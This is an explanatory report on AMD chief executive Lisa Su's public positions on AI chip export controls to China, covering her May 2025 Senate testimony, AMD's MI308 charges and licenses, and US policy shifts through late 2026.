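# Lisa Su on AI, Export Controls and the AI Race

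## Lisa Su, AMD and the first limits on chip sales, 2014 to May 7, 2025

Lisa Su is an electrical engineer who has been chief executive of Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), an American chip designer, since October 2014 and later also became chair of its board. According to Stratechery's *An Interview with AMD CEO Lisa Su About Solving Hard Problems* (June 2024), Su came to the United States from Taiwan as a young child, earned a doctorate at MIT and worked at Texas Instruments, IBM and the chipmaker Freescale before joining AMD in 2012. AMD was on the verge of bankruptcy when she took over, according to Robison (2022) in *‘It’s like running a different company every two years’*. Fortune (2022) put the company's market value at about $2 billion in 2014 and $93 billion in October 2022, even after a steep fall from the year before.

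Su explains AMD's recovery mostly by what the company chose not to do. When she arrived, more than 90 percent of AMD's business was in personal computers, and the fashionable move in 2014 was into phone chips. Su told Stratechery that AMD stayed out of phones because other companies were better at them, and focused on fast processors instead, a plan she expected to take about five years.

### What AMD sells, and who makes it

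AMD sells EPYC processors for servers, Ryzen processors for personal computers, Radeon graphics chips, custom chips for game consoles, and Instinct AI accelerators. AMD (2025) reported revenue of $7.4 billion for the first quarter of 2025. Half of that, $3.7 billion, came from data centers, the warehouses of servers where most AI runs. Another $2.9 billion came from PCs and gaming, and the rest from chips that go inside other equipment.

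AMD is "fabless", meaning it designs chips and pays other firms to make them in their factories, or fabs. It spun off its own factories as GlobalFoundries before Su became chief executive. AMD's main manufacturer is now TSMC of Taiwan. Su described the arrangement to Stratechery as a partnership in which AMD stays involved from the first idea for a product, sometimes five years ahead, until the chips ship in volume.

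A drawback of being fabless is that AMD has to commit money long before it has a sale, because a chip takes many months to make. On the company's earnings call of May 6, 2025, finance chief Jean Hu said AMD had to start production "right now" for chips it meant to sell in the second half of the year, according to MarketBeat's *Advanced Micro Devices Q1 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). If a government changes the rules in the meantime, AMD may have no buyers for the chips it already has or is under contract to buy.

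An AI accelerator is a chip that does huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Developers use accelerators both to train a model, which means adjusting billions of numerical settings until its output improves, and to run the finished model, which engineers call inference. Most accelerators descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first built to draw images for games.

AMD is the second-largest supplier of these chips, as the Taipei Times (2025) noted, but it is far behind Nvidia. AMD's quarterly report for early 2025 lists Nvidia's "dominance" as a risk to its business, partly because Nvidia's chips come with proprietary programming tools, and customers who have built on those tools have a reason to keep buying Nvidia. On the May 2025 call, an analyst put AMD's accelerator sales for 2024 at a little over $5 billion. Nvidia expected to lose about that much, $5.5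 billion, from blocked sales to China alone that spring, Fortune (2025) reported.

### How Su talked about AI before 2025

AI came into Su's public case for AMD gradually. In October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT's release, Su told a Fortune conference that "everybody needs more technology", and gave health care and climate change as examples of problems that would need more computing. Fortune's account of the interview does not mention AI. Her argument was about chips in general, and she made it in a year when falling PC sales had cut AMD's expected quarterly revenue by $1 billion.

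In December 2023 AMD launched the MI300 series, which gave it a product to sell into the AI boom. In the June 2024 interview Su called chips "foundational to so much of what we do" and listed some AI work, game consoles and cloud computing as uses that would justify custom designs. The reasoning was that custom chips are expensive to design, so they pay off only when a customer buys in very large numbers.

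AMD also forecast that the market for data center accelerators would be worth $500 billion in 2028. That figure gives a sense of how much money was at stake in decisions about who may buy American chips.

### Thresholds and licenses

The United States controls chip sales to China through licenses rather than an outright ban. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, keeps a list of controlled goods defined by their technical performance. A company that wants to send a chip above the performance threshold to China must first apply for an export license, which BIS can grant or refuse. In some cases BIS applies a "presumption of denial", which means it normally refuses but can make exceptions. BIS also keeps a separate list of foreign companies whose purchases need scrutiny, whatever they are buying. The Congressional Research Service's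 *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the system and its history.

Under the foreign direct product rule, US export controls can apply to a chip made in a foreign factory if its makers used American technology, software or equipment. A designer like AMD, with most of its production in Taiwan, is therefore as exposed to the controls as a company with a factory in Texas.

The first broad limits on AI chips came in October 2022. The Biden administration said it worried that China would use advanced computing for military purposes, and the new rules kept Nvidia and AMD from selling their most powerful accelerators to Chinese buyers. Because the rules set a performance threshold, engineers knew exactly what they could still sell. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips for China, slowing the link that carries data between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold them there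 as the A800 and H800. Developers need that link to train large models on many chips at once. Even so, the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its AI model.

In October 2023 BIS closed that gap by requiring licenses for chips that fell just under the old thresholds. It also extended some license requirements to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, to keep them from avoiding the rules by ordering through a subsidiary in a third country. The Congressional Research Service nonetheless says that both Nvidia and AMD adjusted chips to fall just below the limits while keeping them useful for AI.

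Su first commented publicly on the rules on October 11, 2022, four days after they took effect, and her response was mild. She said that national security interests applied to AMD's "very, very most advanced" products and added, "we totally get that." She expected China to remain a big market and said the situation "just needs to be navigated." Asked whether the controls would hurt AMD, she answered, "In the short term, probably not a lot."

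That was a fair forecast, and it was easy to be relaxed about it. China accounted for a quarter of AMD's business at the time, but the rules restricted AI chips, and AMD had a much smaller foothold than Nvidia in China's AI chip market. Most of AMD's other business there could continue. In the first quarter of 2025, Su was still naming Alibaba and Tencent among the cloud companies launching new services on AMD's server processors.

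### The chips AMD made for China

AMD's position changed once it had an accelerator that Chinese companies might want. It designed a weaker version for them, and in early 2024 it hoped to get clearance to sell it. US officials said the chip was still too powerful and would need a license, according to Lee and Hawkins (2024) in *AMD, like Nvidia, tried to make a weaker chip for the Chinese*. Their anonymous sources, who were familiar with the matter, called the chip the MI309. AMD had no immediate comment and BIS declined to comment, so the account rests on those sources, though it is consistent with the purpose of the October 2023 rules.

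Later that month Su met China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, in China. Export Compliance Daily's *AMD, China Discuss Chip Business, Supply Chains* (2024) reported that the ministry quoted her as calling China "one of the focuses of AMD's global strategy" and promising more investment there. The wording comes from an unofficial translation of a Chinese government press release, and the ministry had its own reasons for choosing which remarks to publish. Still, the remarks are close to what Su had said in 2022 about China remaining a big market. AMD's ties to China also predated the AI boom. In 2016, two years into Su's tenure, it had adapted its processor designs for a joint venture with Chinese firms that Washington later put on its restricted list.

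AMD had an accelerator it could sell in China, the MI308, a less powerful relative of the MI300. Quartz's *The new bottleneck in the AI race* (2025) explained that the company had built it to meet the earlier export thresholds. In April 2025 the Trump administration imposed a new license requirement on the MI308 and Nvidia's equivalent, the H20. The requirement applied to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, to other countries under US arms embargoes, and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in any of them.

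AMD had designed two chips around the rules, and whether each one complied turned out to depend on timing. Selling just under a threshold is difficult in practice because, if the government's aim is to hold back Chinese AI, a chip good enough for Chinese AI companies to want is a natural candidate for the next rule. But AMD had followed the rules as they stood and paid for chips on that basis.

### What the April 2025 rule cost

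News reports have tended to conflate two kinds of cost, charges and lost revenue. A charge is the loss a company records when it can no longer expect to recover what it spent on inventory.

AMD first estimated the charge in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors signed on April 16. It expected to lose up to about $800 million on inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves. It planned to apply for licenses but warned that it might not get them.

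Three weeks later, on the May 6 earnings call, Hu said she expected the license requirement to reduce second-quarter sales by $700 million and 2025 sales by about $1.5 billion. AMD forecast second-quarter sales of $7.4 billion, which would have been around $8.1 billion without the rule. Su told analysts that most of the lost sales would fall in the second and third quarters and very little in the fourth, because AMD had already planned to sell its next generation of accelerators, the MI350 series, outside China.

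AMD (2025) reported on August 5 that the charge, booked in the second quarter, was approximately $800 million. The company's adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 43 percent. Without the charge, it would have been about 54 percent. The charge also accounts for all of AMD's $134 million operating loss under standard accounting. The U.S. government was still reviewing AMD's license applications for the MI308, so the company left the chip's Chinese sales out of its next forecast too.

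These sums are large, but they did not threaten AMD's survival. Revenue that quarter was a record $7.7 billion, up 32 percent on the year before, and a year later AMD (2026) reported $11.5 billion. On the May call, Su had called the MI308 problem "well contained" and still expected AMD's accelerator sales to grow by a strong double-digit percentage in 2025. Hu said the MI308 earned less per dollar of sales than most of AMD's accelerators.

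### The day before the hearing

On the same call, an analyst asked Su how much of the $500 billion market was in China. Su replied that AMD had "always expected" some limits on sending leading-edge GPUs there and had allowed for them in the estimate. In the MarketBeat transcript, she then says that this "dramatically changes" the size of the market, which contradicts her previous sentence. The most likely explanation is that the transcript omitted a "don't". It contains other errors, such as "Rock'em" for AMD's ROCm software.

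The analyst also asked about the AI diffusion rule, a Biden administration measure that was due to take effect that month and would have limited chip exports to most countries. Su called it "a very fine balance" and said AMD was working with the government on it. She argued that American companies had the leading technology and should want other countries to adopt it as their main platform.

The next day, May 7, Su told CNBC that there should be "a balance between export controls for national security" and "the widest possible adoption of our technology", which she said would be good for American jobs and the economy. Shilov quotes her in *After projecting losses of $1.5 billion, AMD CEO Lisa Su calls for*, though the "losses" in the headline are revenue that AMD forecast it would miss out on. The article also sets out the argument that Chinese firms would develop competing standards if American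 firms left the market. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said on CNBC a day earlier that China could soon be a $50 billion market for AI chips and that missing it would be "a tremendous loss" for an American company.

Su still accepted the national security case, as she had in October 2022. In 2022 the Chinese market was something for AMD to navigate, but by May 2025 Su was presenting foreign sales as an American interest that the government should weigh against security when it wrote the rules. AMD was by then forecasting $1.5 billion in lost revenue, which doesn't make her argument wrong but is a reason to ask for evidence beyond her word. In the remarks Shilov quoted, Su didn't name a chip or a threshold that would strike the right balance.

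## The Senate testimony of May 8, 2025

The day after her CNBC interview, Su appeared before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation for just over three hours. The other witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; and Michael Intrator, chief executive of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. Su told the senators that AMD had "deep partnerships" with Microsoft and OpenAI, so the panel was unlikely to argue with her. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the printed record of the hearing, also contains the witnesses' later written answers to senators.

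Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the hearing, wanted Congress to regulate AI as lightly as it had regulated the internet in the 1990s. He blamed heavy regulation for Europe's weakness in technology and promised a bill to remove barriers to AI adoption. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, focused more on standards and exports. She wanted to sell American chips widely, provided the buying countries kept them from reaching China and let American cloud companies operate within their borders. Cruz and Cantwell had together urged the Biden administration not to adopt the AI diffusion rule, so Su had a friendly audience on export policy.

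### Five priorities

In *Testimony for the Record*, Su (2025) called AI "the most transformative technology of our time" and warned that American leadership "is not guaranteed". She then listed five national priorities.

The first was speed. Su wanted better and more efficient chips, more data centers, and "reliable, affordable, and clean energy sources" to run them. She also wanted AI to run on PCs, vehicles and medical tools as well as in the cloud. She named no law or permit that Congress should change. In her oral statement, she cited OpenAI's data center project in Abilene, Texas, as an example of the progress that follows when computing can expand as fast as the private sector wants.

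Su's second priority was open ecosystems, in which hardware, software and models from different suppliers work together. She again asked for support in general terms and did not propose a rule.

Su's third priority was manufacturing. She wanted the United States to make more advanced chips and do more of the packaging, the stage at which manufacturers connect finished chips to each other and to memory. AMD was one of the first companies to have chips made at TSMC's new factory in Arizona. In her written answers, Su said that leading-edge manufacturing would take years to build and that it was "not viable" to put all of it in one location. She told Senator Amy Klobuchar that most high-end packaging capacity was in Asia and that the United States was running out of time to take the lead.

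Su also asked Klobuchar for targeted tax incentives and refundable research credits for chip design. This request was among her most concrete to Congress and would help AMD directly. When Cantwell asked in writing how tariffs would affect AMD's plans, Su restated her support for American manufacturing and gave no estimate of the cost.

The fourth priority, talent, covered science education, job training and immigration. Su told Senator Andy Kim that the country had very good engineers but needed more of them, including the best international students. In a written answer to Senator Todd Young, she listed shortages of PhD-level AI researchers, engineers who can apply AI in fields like health care, and semiconductor specialists. She wrote that if those people do not work in the United States, they will work elsewhere, including for "strategic competitors".

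Finally, Su asked the government to balance national security against "the widespread adoption of U.S. technologies". She wanted clear and consistent rules, written in closer collaboration with industry. The policy she named was the AI diffusion rule. She did not mention the MI308, or the charge AMD expected on it, in either her written or oral statement.

### The AI diffusion rule and its withdrawal

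The Biden administration issued the rule in January 2025, days before leaving office. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, it would have exempted eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, from its restrictions. It would have capped the chips that about 120 other countries could import and barred adversaries such as China and Russia from importing any.

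The rule would have imposed a worldwide license requirement on certain advanced chips. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025), it would also have introduced the first export controls on model weights, the numerical settings of a trained model. BIS gave companies 120 days, until May 15, to comply with most of the rule.

For AMD, the caps mattered most because they covered markets where it could otherwise hope to sell its best accelerators. Smith's written testimony named Switzerland, Poland, India, Israel and Saudi Arabia among the capped countries, and he said customers there now feared losing access to American technology.

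Cruz said in his opening remarks that President Trump had already confirmed a plan to rescind the rule, so the hearing did not cause the rescission. BIS announced the rescission on May 13 and told its enforcement officers not to apply the rule. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025) noted that BIS promised a replacement but did not give its date or contents.

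BIS loosened only some of its controls. On the same day, it issued guidance on China's own advanced chips, on chips used to train AI models, and on preventing the diversion of chips to forbidden buyers, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). The license requirement on the MI308 was a separate measure and stayed in place.

At the hearing, Cruz asked what should replace the rule. He said Nvidia wanted American chips everywhere, "even in China", while others wanted to restrict at least the most advanced processors. Su said "some restrictions are necessary" and asked for simple, stable rules that would protect American technology while letting allies use it. She added that "the devil is in the details" and did not say which of the two positions she preferred.

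Altman also accepted some limits. He said OpenAI intended to build its largest data centers and train its models in the United States, and to build data centers in partner countries for running finished models.

Smith gave the most detailed answer. He wanted to drop the caps but keep security standards, so that even the most advanced GPUs could go to data centers abroad if a trusted company ran them. The operator would have to guard against theft and hacking, prevent diversion of the chips, keep the Chinese military out, and block uses such as designing a biological weapon. His answer was specific enough for an official to start drafting a rule, while Su described qualities that most people would want in any rule without saying what it should allow.

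### The adoption argument

Su argued for selling widely abroad on the premise that American AI technology is the best in the world today. None of the other witnesses disputed this, though Altman and Smith both thought the lead was narrow.

Su then argued that countries unable to get American chips would use chips from elsewhere. She told Senator Tim Sheehy that there was "a hunger for AI" and that countries would "choose what is available", including from China. In her written statement she said that the alternatives "may be less advanced today but will mature over time". She explained in her oral statement that this is because "usage really spurs innovation".

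Su also argued that the same process can work in America's favor. She told Kim that when more people adopt the leading technology, more developers work on improving it, and the lead grows. If she is right, refusing a sale does damage twice, because American suppliers lose a group of developers and a competitor gains them.

Su's argument depends heavily on whether a competitor has chips to sell, but she gave the senators no figures on Chinese supply. In his written testimony, Smith reported early signs that China was offering developing countries subsidized access to "scarce chips", which suggests that China wanted these customers but had few chips to spare. If supply is that short, a country refused American chips may have to wait or buy fewer, and China would gain less than Su's argument implies.

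Su also offered no historical example, but Smith cited Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that Western companies such as Lucent and Nokia set the early international standards, and that Huawei then overtook them in many countries through its own research and through sales subsidized by the Chinese government. Once its equipment was in place, it was hard to replace. This is good evidence that an early supplier can lock in a market, but weaker evidence for Su's point about refused buyers, because in Smith's account Huawei won on price and investment, not because Washington had stopped anyone from buying Western equipment.

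In her written statement, Su applied the argument to "our international partners" and did not mention China. When Cantwell asked about export strategy, Su said that allies should get American technology "with the appropriate controls in place", and that she used the word allies "in the very broadest sense". She mentioned China in her answer to Sheehy, but as a rival seller. The distinction between partners and China matters because the argument is strongest for a country like Poland or India, whose developers the United States would be glad to have on its platforms. Selling to China raises further objections because China is also a competitor.

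### How close China was

Cruz asked each witness who was winning the AI race and how close China was. Su, speaking only about chips, said America was ahead but the Chinese were "certainly catching up because there are many ways to do things". She added that "you can get a lot done" even without the best chips.

Altman thought the American lead in models was "not a huge amount of time". Smith said the race was close and would depend on whose technology the rest of the world adopted, noting that 78 percent of people live outside the United States and China.

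Su returned to the subject when Cruz asked about DeepSeek, the Chinese company that had used Nvidia's weakened H800 chips. Altman said its model was "not a huge deal". Su and Smith placed it "somewhere in between" a shock and a minor event. Su concluded that developers who face constraints find other methods, and she thought the model's open-source release had probably mattered most.

Both supporters and opponents of export controls could cite this answer. If Chinese developers can work around a shortage of good chips, the controls achieve less than intended. But developers look for workarounds because the shortage puts them at a disadvantage, and Su said that American models were "clearly, the best by far". She did not tell the senators whether she thought the controls on China had been worthwhile. She recommended that the United States innovate faster.

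### Standards and regulation

Cantwell asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether the country needs NIST, the federal standards agency, to set standards. Su, Intrator and Smith said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

The gap between Su and Altman narrowed later in the hearing. Cruz asked how harmful it would be to require government approval before companies release AI systems. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He added that he was nervous about setting standards too early but did not mind a government body adopting them once industry had worked them out. Su replied only that she agreed with Altman's comments. Opposing prior approval is consistent with her support for NIST, whose guidance is voluntary, but it is unclear from her brief reply whether she shared Altman's worry about setting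 standards too early.

Su explained her "yes" in a written answer to Cantwell. She praised NIST's risk management framework, a voluntary guide to finding and handling the risks of a technology, because NIST had developed it in public, which gave customers confidence. She wrote that AMD had relied on it. She wanted industry groups to write standards for chip design, and NIST to work with companies on standards that protect national security, such as those for cybersecurity and "silicon providence" (presumably a slip for provenance, meaning proof of where a chip came from).

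Altman wanted NIST to improve the science of measuring what AI models can do. Smith wrote that even within the industry there was little agreement on which AI risks were most likely or how to test for them, and he wanted NIST to help settle those questions. Su's examples, by contrast, were about the security of hardware and networks.

Cruz ended by asking whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" on state AI regulation, or some other way for federal law to override state law. Su said that an "aligned Federal approach" with "really thoughtful regulation" would be very much appreciated. She preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but she didn't endorse the ten-year period or say what thoughtful regulation would contain. Altman asked for one federal approach with a light touch. Smith wanted the federal government to lead on product safety and reviews before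 release.

### Open ecosystems as a check on power

Senator Gary Peters contrasted AMD's open model with Nvidia's closed one and asked about the advantages and disadvantages. Su named only advantages, saying that good ideas can come from many companies and that customers can choose the best product at each level. Earlier, when Peters asked about open standards, she had said that openness keeps the country from being "dependent on a single ecosystem".

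She expanded on this in a written answer to Senator Jacky Rosen, writing that open ecosystems help avoid concentrating "risk, capability, or decision-making power in the hands of a few companies". She thought this would matter more as AI came to support defense and intelligence work. She also argued that open software is safer because more people can find and fix its flaws.

Concentration is a real concern and also a very convenient one for AMD, which is trying to win customers from Nvidia. Rosen had asked whether Congress should consider requiring systems to work together or securing computing power for researchers. Su praised interoperability at length but did not say whether the law should require it.

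Su's answer also left out a drawback that Altman had acknowledged at the hearing. Altman called open-weight models "a great thing on the whole" but said that, with so many in circulation, it would be impossible to stop people from generating deepfakes. Su's claim about security is most convincing for software, where users can install a corrected version. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Su, who defended open models again in 2026, did not address that difference in her answer.

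### Screening customers and naming threats

Senator Brian Schatz asked what AMD does to keep its products out of the wrong hands. Su replied that every order must pass an export compliance review. AMD checks potential customers against sanctions lists and commercial databases, and its software blocks prohibited sales. It collects sales records on indirect customers, who buy through another company, and investigates further if something looks suspicious. All employees take yearly training.

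These are sensible precautions, but Su gave no numbers, such as how many orders AMD had refused or how many of its chips had been diverted. She also did not describe a way to find chips that customers later resell. Asked how to make sure competitors took the same precautions, she suggested encouraging them and giving the government enough resources to check.

Schatz then asked what Su considered the greatest national security threat from China's use of AI. She said AMD was "not in a position to identify or prioritize national security threats". On recommendations, she cited the export regulations, which she said already describe the threats, and AMD's compliance with them.

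Schatz asked Smith and Intrator the same question, and both answered. Smith listed surveillance, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Intrator named China's policy of sharing technology between its civilian companies and its military, and its efforts to spread its AI abroad. A chip company has no special access to intelligence, so it is reasonable for Su to defer to officials who do, but CoreWeave has no obvious advantage over AMD in this respect. Su was also asking the government to balance security against foreign sales, and it's hard to judge that balance without some view of how serious the threats are.

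### Chip efficiency and household bills

Senator John Fetterman, citing a government laboratory, wrote that data centers might use up to 12 percent of US electricity by 2028, and asked how hardware makers could help. Su acknowledged that, without planning, the burden could fall "unfairly on everyday Americans who share the grid". She wanted companies to work with utilities and policymakers so that households would not pay for the industry's growth.

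She wrote that AMD's own contribution was to get more computing out of each unit of energy. Much of the waste comes from moving data. A chip uses far more energy to fetch data from distant memory than from memory close to its processors, so AMD puts more memory on each new generation of Instinct accelerators. At the hearing she had told Rosen that AMD's chips had become 30 times more efficient over the last few years.

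Even as chips become more efficient, the country's electricity demand can rise if AI use grows faster than efficiency. Altman wrote in his prepared statement that the cost of using AI falls about tenfold each year and that "lower prices lead to much more use". Smith offered households more direct protection. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that Microsoft had asked Wisconsin's utility regulator to raise the company's own rates so that its neighbors would not pay for grid improvements. AMD does not run data centers on that scale, and Su made no comparable commitment on behalf of its customers.

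### Risks from AI systems themselves

The dangers Su discussed were mostly that America might fall behind, chips might reach the wrong buyers, supply chains might fail and a few companies might hold too much power. Her written statement did not discuss what an AI system might do wrong or what people might do with it. She did not mention testing models before release, their use in cyberattacks or weapons, or the possibility that people could lose control of them. Her written answers came closest to these subjects when she praised NIST's framework and told Young about the need for engineers who can "safely and responsibly integrate AI" into important industries.

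Altman and Smith both raised these risks, though neither was pushing for strict regulation. Altman wrote in his prepared statement that the abilities that make advanced AI useful "will also create new risk areas", and that OpenAI tests its models for them. Smith spoke of models that could help someone create a pandemic.

Some of the difference comes from the questions. Cantwell asked Altman and Smith in writing whether they supported the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, but did not ask Su. Senators also had less reason to press Su about model safety, because AMD makes the chips that models run on rather than the best-known models. But Su chose what to say in her opening statement. She told the committee she had thought about "the most important things to say today", and model safety was not one of her five points.

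## Selling AI chips to China, May 2025 to December 2026

In July 2025, three months after halting the sales with a license requirement that cost AMD $800 million, the Trump administration reversed its policy and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipping the H20 to China, as Becher explained in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. BIS also resumed its review of AMD's license applications for the MI308. Sales took longer to restart, and AMD recorded no MI308 revenue from China in the third quarter of 2025.

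### The 15 percent deal

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD made an unusual deal with the White House. In exchange for licenses to export Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 to China, each company would give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales.

The legal objection comes from a clause in the US Constitution: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Critics argued that if a company must pay the government to export, the payment is a tax on exports, whatever the two sides call it. The Supreme Court lets the government charge exporters for services they use, but in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) it struck down a port fee on exports because the fee depended on the value of the cargo and not on what the exporter used. A flat share of AMD's revenue has the same weakness. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the licensing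 system, also forbids the government to charge for considering an application.

The administration could answer that AMD had agreed to pay, though a company has little choice when the government can refuse its license. A better answer is that TSMC makes most of AMD's chips in Taiwan, so an MI308 sold to a Chinese buyer might never be exported from an American state. AMD was the obvious party to challenge the deal in court, but it wanted the licenses. Legal questions aside, the payment did not reduce the chip's usefulness to the Chinese military, which was supposed to be the reason for controlling it.

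Su told analysts in November 2025 that AMD had "received some licenses for MI308", HotHardware reported in *AMD Crushes Earnings With Record Revenue On AI Chip And Gaming Demand*. She thanked the administration for its support but called the situation fluid, according to TrendForce, and said AMD was still working out how much Chinese customers wanted to buy. In December she said AMD held licenses for some MI308 shipments and was prepared to pay the 15 percent.

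AMD then reported about $390 million of MI308 revenue from China for the fourth quarter of 2025. The 15 percent fee on those sales would have been $58.5 million, or about half a percent of AMD's $10.27 billion revenue that quarter. The reopening was worth far more to AMD than that. Because it could now sell chips it had written off, the company also reversed about $360 million of its earlier charge, which cut the year's net charge to roughly $440 million.

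It is unclear whether the US government ever collected the money. Su's statement shows only that AMD was willing to pay. PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes company filings, described the government's claim on the MI308 revenue as "mooted".

The sales also shrank quickly. AMD expected only about $100 million of MI308 revenue from China in the first quarter of 2026 and assumed none after that, according to MarketBeat (2026). That February, Su said of the Chinese market, "We're still waiting" (Sun, 2026, *AMD Returns to China, Reporting $390 Million in Q4 Revenue*).

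### The January 2026 rule

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received a 25 percent cut. AMD's equivalent of the H200 is the MI325X, an accelerator it designed for the world market and did not weaken for China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into effect on January 13, 2026. It had presumed it would deny licenses for such chips, but now promised to consider each application on its merits if the applicant met certain conditions. Its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) lists three of them. The seller must show that the exports will not reduce the production capacity available to American customers. The Chinese buyer must have compliance procedures, including screening of its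 own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers* adds that China may not receive more than half the number of chips sold to American customers, and that buyers may not use them for military purposes.

The testing requirement also helps with the constitutional problem. A chip made in Taiwan has to enter the United States for testing before it can go to China, so the government can tax it as an import. The day after BIS announced the rule, Trump imposed a 25 percent import tariff on a narrow set of chips not intended for use in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. The Constitution lets the government tax imports, so this arrangement is easier to defend than the 15 percent deal. A critic could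 still call it a disguised export tax, since it falls on chips that are about to be re-exported.

The tariff did not clearly replace the 15 percent deal. Supply Chain Dive reported that the tariff covered chips including the H200 and the MI325X, while the deal had covered the weaker H20 and MI308. The government probably found a sounder way to take its share of the new sales and left it unclear whether the old fee still applied.

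### Su in Beijing

On May 18, 2026, Su met Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's most senior official for trade and the economy, at the Great Hall of the People. Trump had finished a state visit to China two days earlier. According to The Next Web's *AMD’s Lisa Su meets China’s vice premier in Beijing* (2026), Su said AMD was willing to keep expanding its operations in China and to invest more there. The article gives no sum, site or date for the investment. She had made nearly the same promise to China's commerce minister in 2024.

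The Next Web also wrote that AMD could sell the MI308 to China without special approval, but Su said AMD needed licenses. Her statements are better evidence than the article.

AMD sells much more in China than AI accelerators. The company billed customers in China and Hong Kong about $7.75 billion in 2025, or 22.4 percent of its revenue, according to China Money Network's *AMD Shares Slide as China Firmware Allegations Put Lisa Su Under Scrutiny* (2026). The fourth-quarter MI308 sales were about a twentieth of that. Su therefore had good reason to stay friendly with Beijing even if AMD never sold another accelerator there, and her pledge should not be read as being about AI chips alone.

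### Washington tightens again

Less than two weeks after the Beijing meeting, BIS issued guidance on Chinese companies that buy chips abroad. It stated that sellers need a license to supply advanced chips to any company with headquarters in China, or to its subsidiaries, wherever they are. A BIS spokesperson said these requirements had "been in place since 2023" (Quartz, 2026). The reminder was apparently necessary, since a chip industry source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of Nvidia and AMD chips might have reached such subsidiaries in the previous year, according to Wccftech. This is one anonymous person's estimate, and it does not separate Nvidia's chips from AMD's.

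A Chinese company could also lease computing time from someone who owned chips in Malaysia. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule to close this gap as well.

Congress meanwhile tried to write limits on chip sales into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill, to which lawmakers attach other proposals because it usually passes. An earlier attempt failed in December 2025, when lawmakers kept out a measure that would have made Nvidia and AMD offer their chips to American customers before selling to China, as Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported.

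In July 2026 senators prepared to add three bills to the Senate's version. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a news article that the senator's office reposted, describes them:

- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over AI chip sales to countries such as China, and would ban sales of the most advanced chips for 18 months.
- The MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.
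- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their AI chips abroad, to combat smuggling.

The first bill could reduce AMD's sales. The second does not restrict AMD's products and would hold back the factories that supply its Chinese rivals. The third would help AMD find chips that a customer had resold, filling a gap in the customer checks that Su had described to the Senate.

Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the Trump administration to remove or soften the provisions, including the AI Overwatch Act. Mills writes for a small AI news site, so the claim needs some caution. It is consistent with the July article reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. That article described "significant opposition in the tech industry to all three bills" but did not name AMD. Neither account attributes any lobbying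 to Su personally.

Political opposition to the chipmakers grew in the autumn. On November 12, after a scandal at Nvidia, House Speaker Mike Johnson said consensus was growing in Congress to limit chip exports to China, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Six days later, Senate Banking Committee Chair Tim Scott announced that Jensen Huang and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had agreed to testify, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

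### Diverted chips and stray firmware

AMD also faced an allegation in September 2026 that its restricted chips were available in China. The company replied that the chips had been diverted, meaning someone had moved them there after a sale to a permitted buyer. If so, AMD may have broken no rule, but its screening still failed to keep the chips out of China.

A second allegation came on November 19 from Hunterbrook Media, whose affiliated investment fund had bet on a fall in AMD's share price. It concerned IEIT Systems, a Chinese server maker that the Commerce Department had put on its restricted list in March 2025. Hunterbrook found at least six newer versions of AMD's firmware, the code that starts up a processor, in updates that IEIT released after that date. Faisal (2026) reported in *AMD Shares Plunge 8% After Short Seller Says Its Firmware Kept Reaching* that AMD rejected the claims.

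Hunterbrook had a financial reason to make the story damaging, but it conceded that it could not prove a violation. It did not establish whether the firmware came from AMD, a distributor or another partner, or whether the transfer was licensed. The finding concerns server processors and is not evidence that AMD sold restricted AI accelerators.

### What BIS approved

On the same day, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals covered the H200 and the MI325X.

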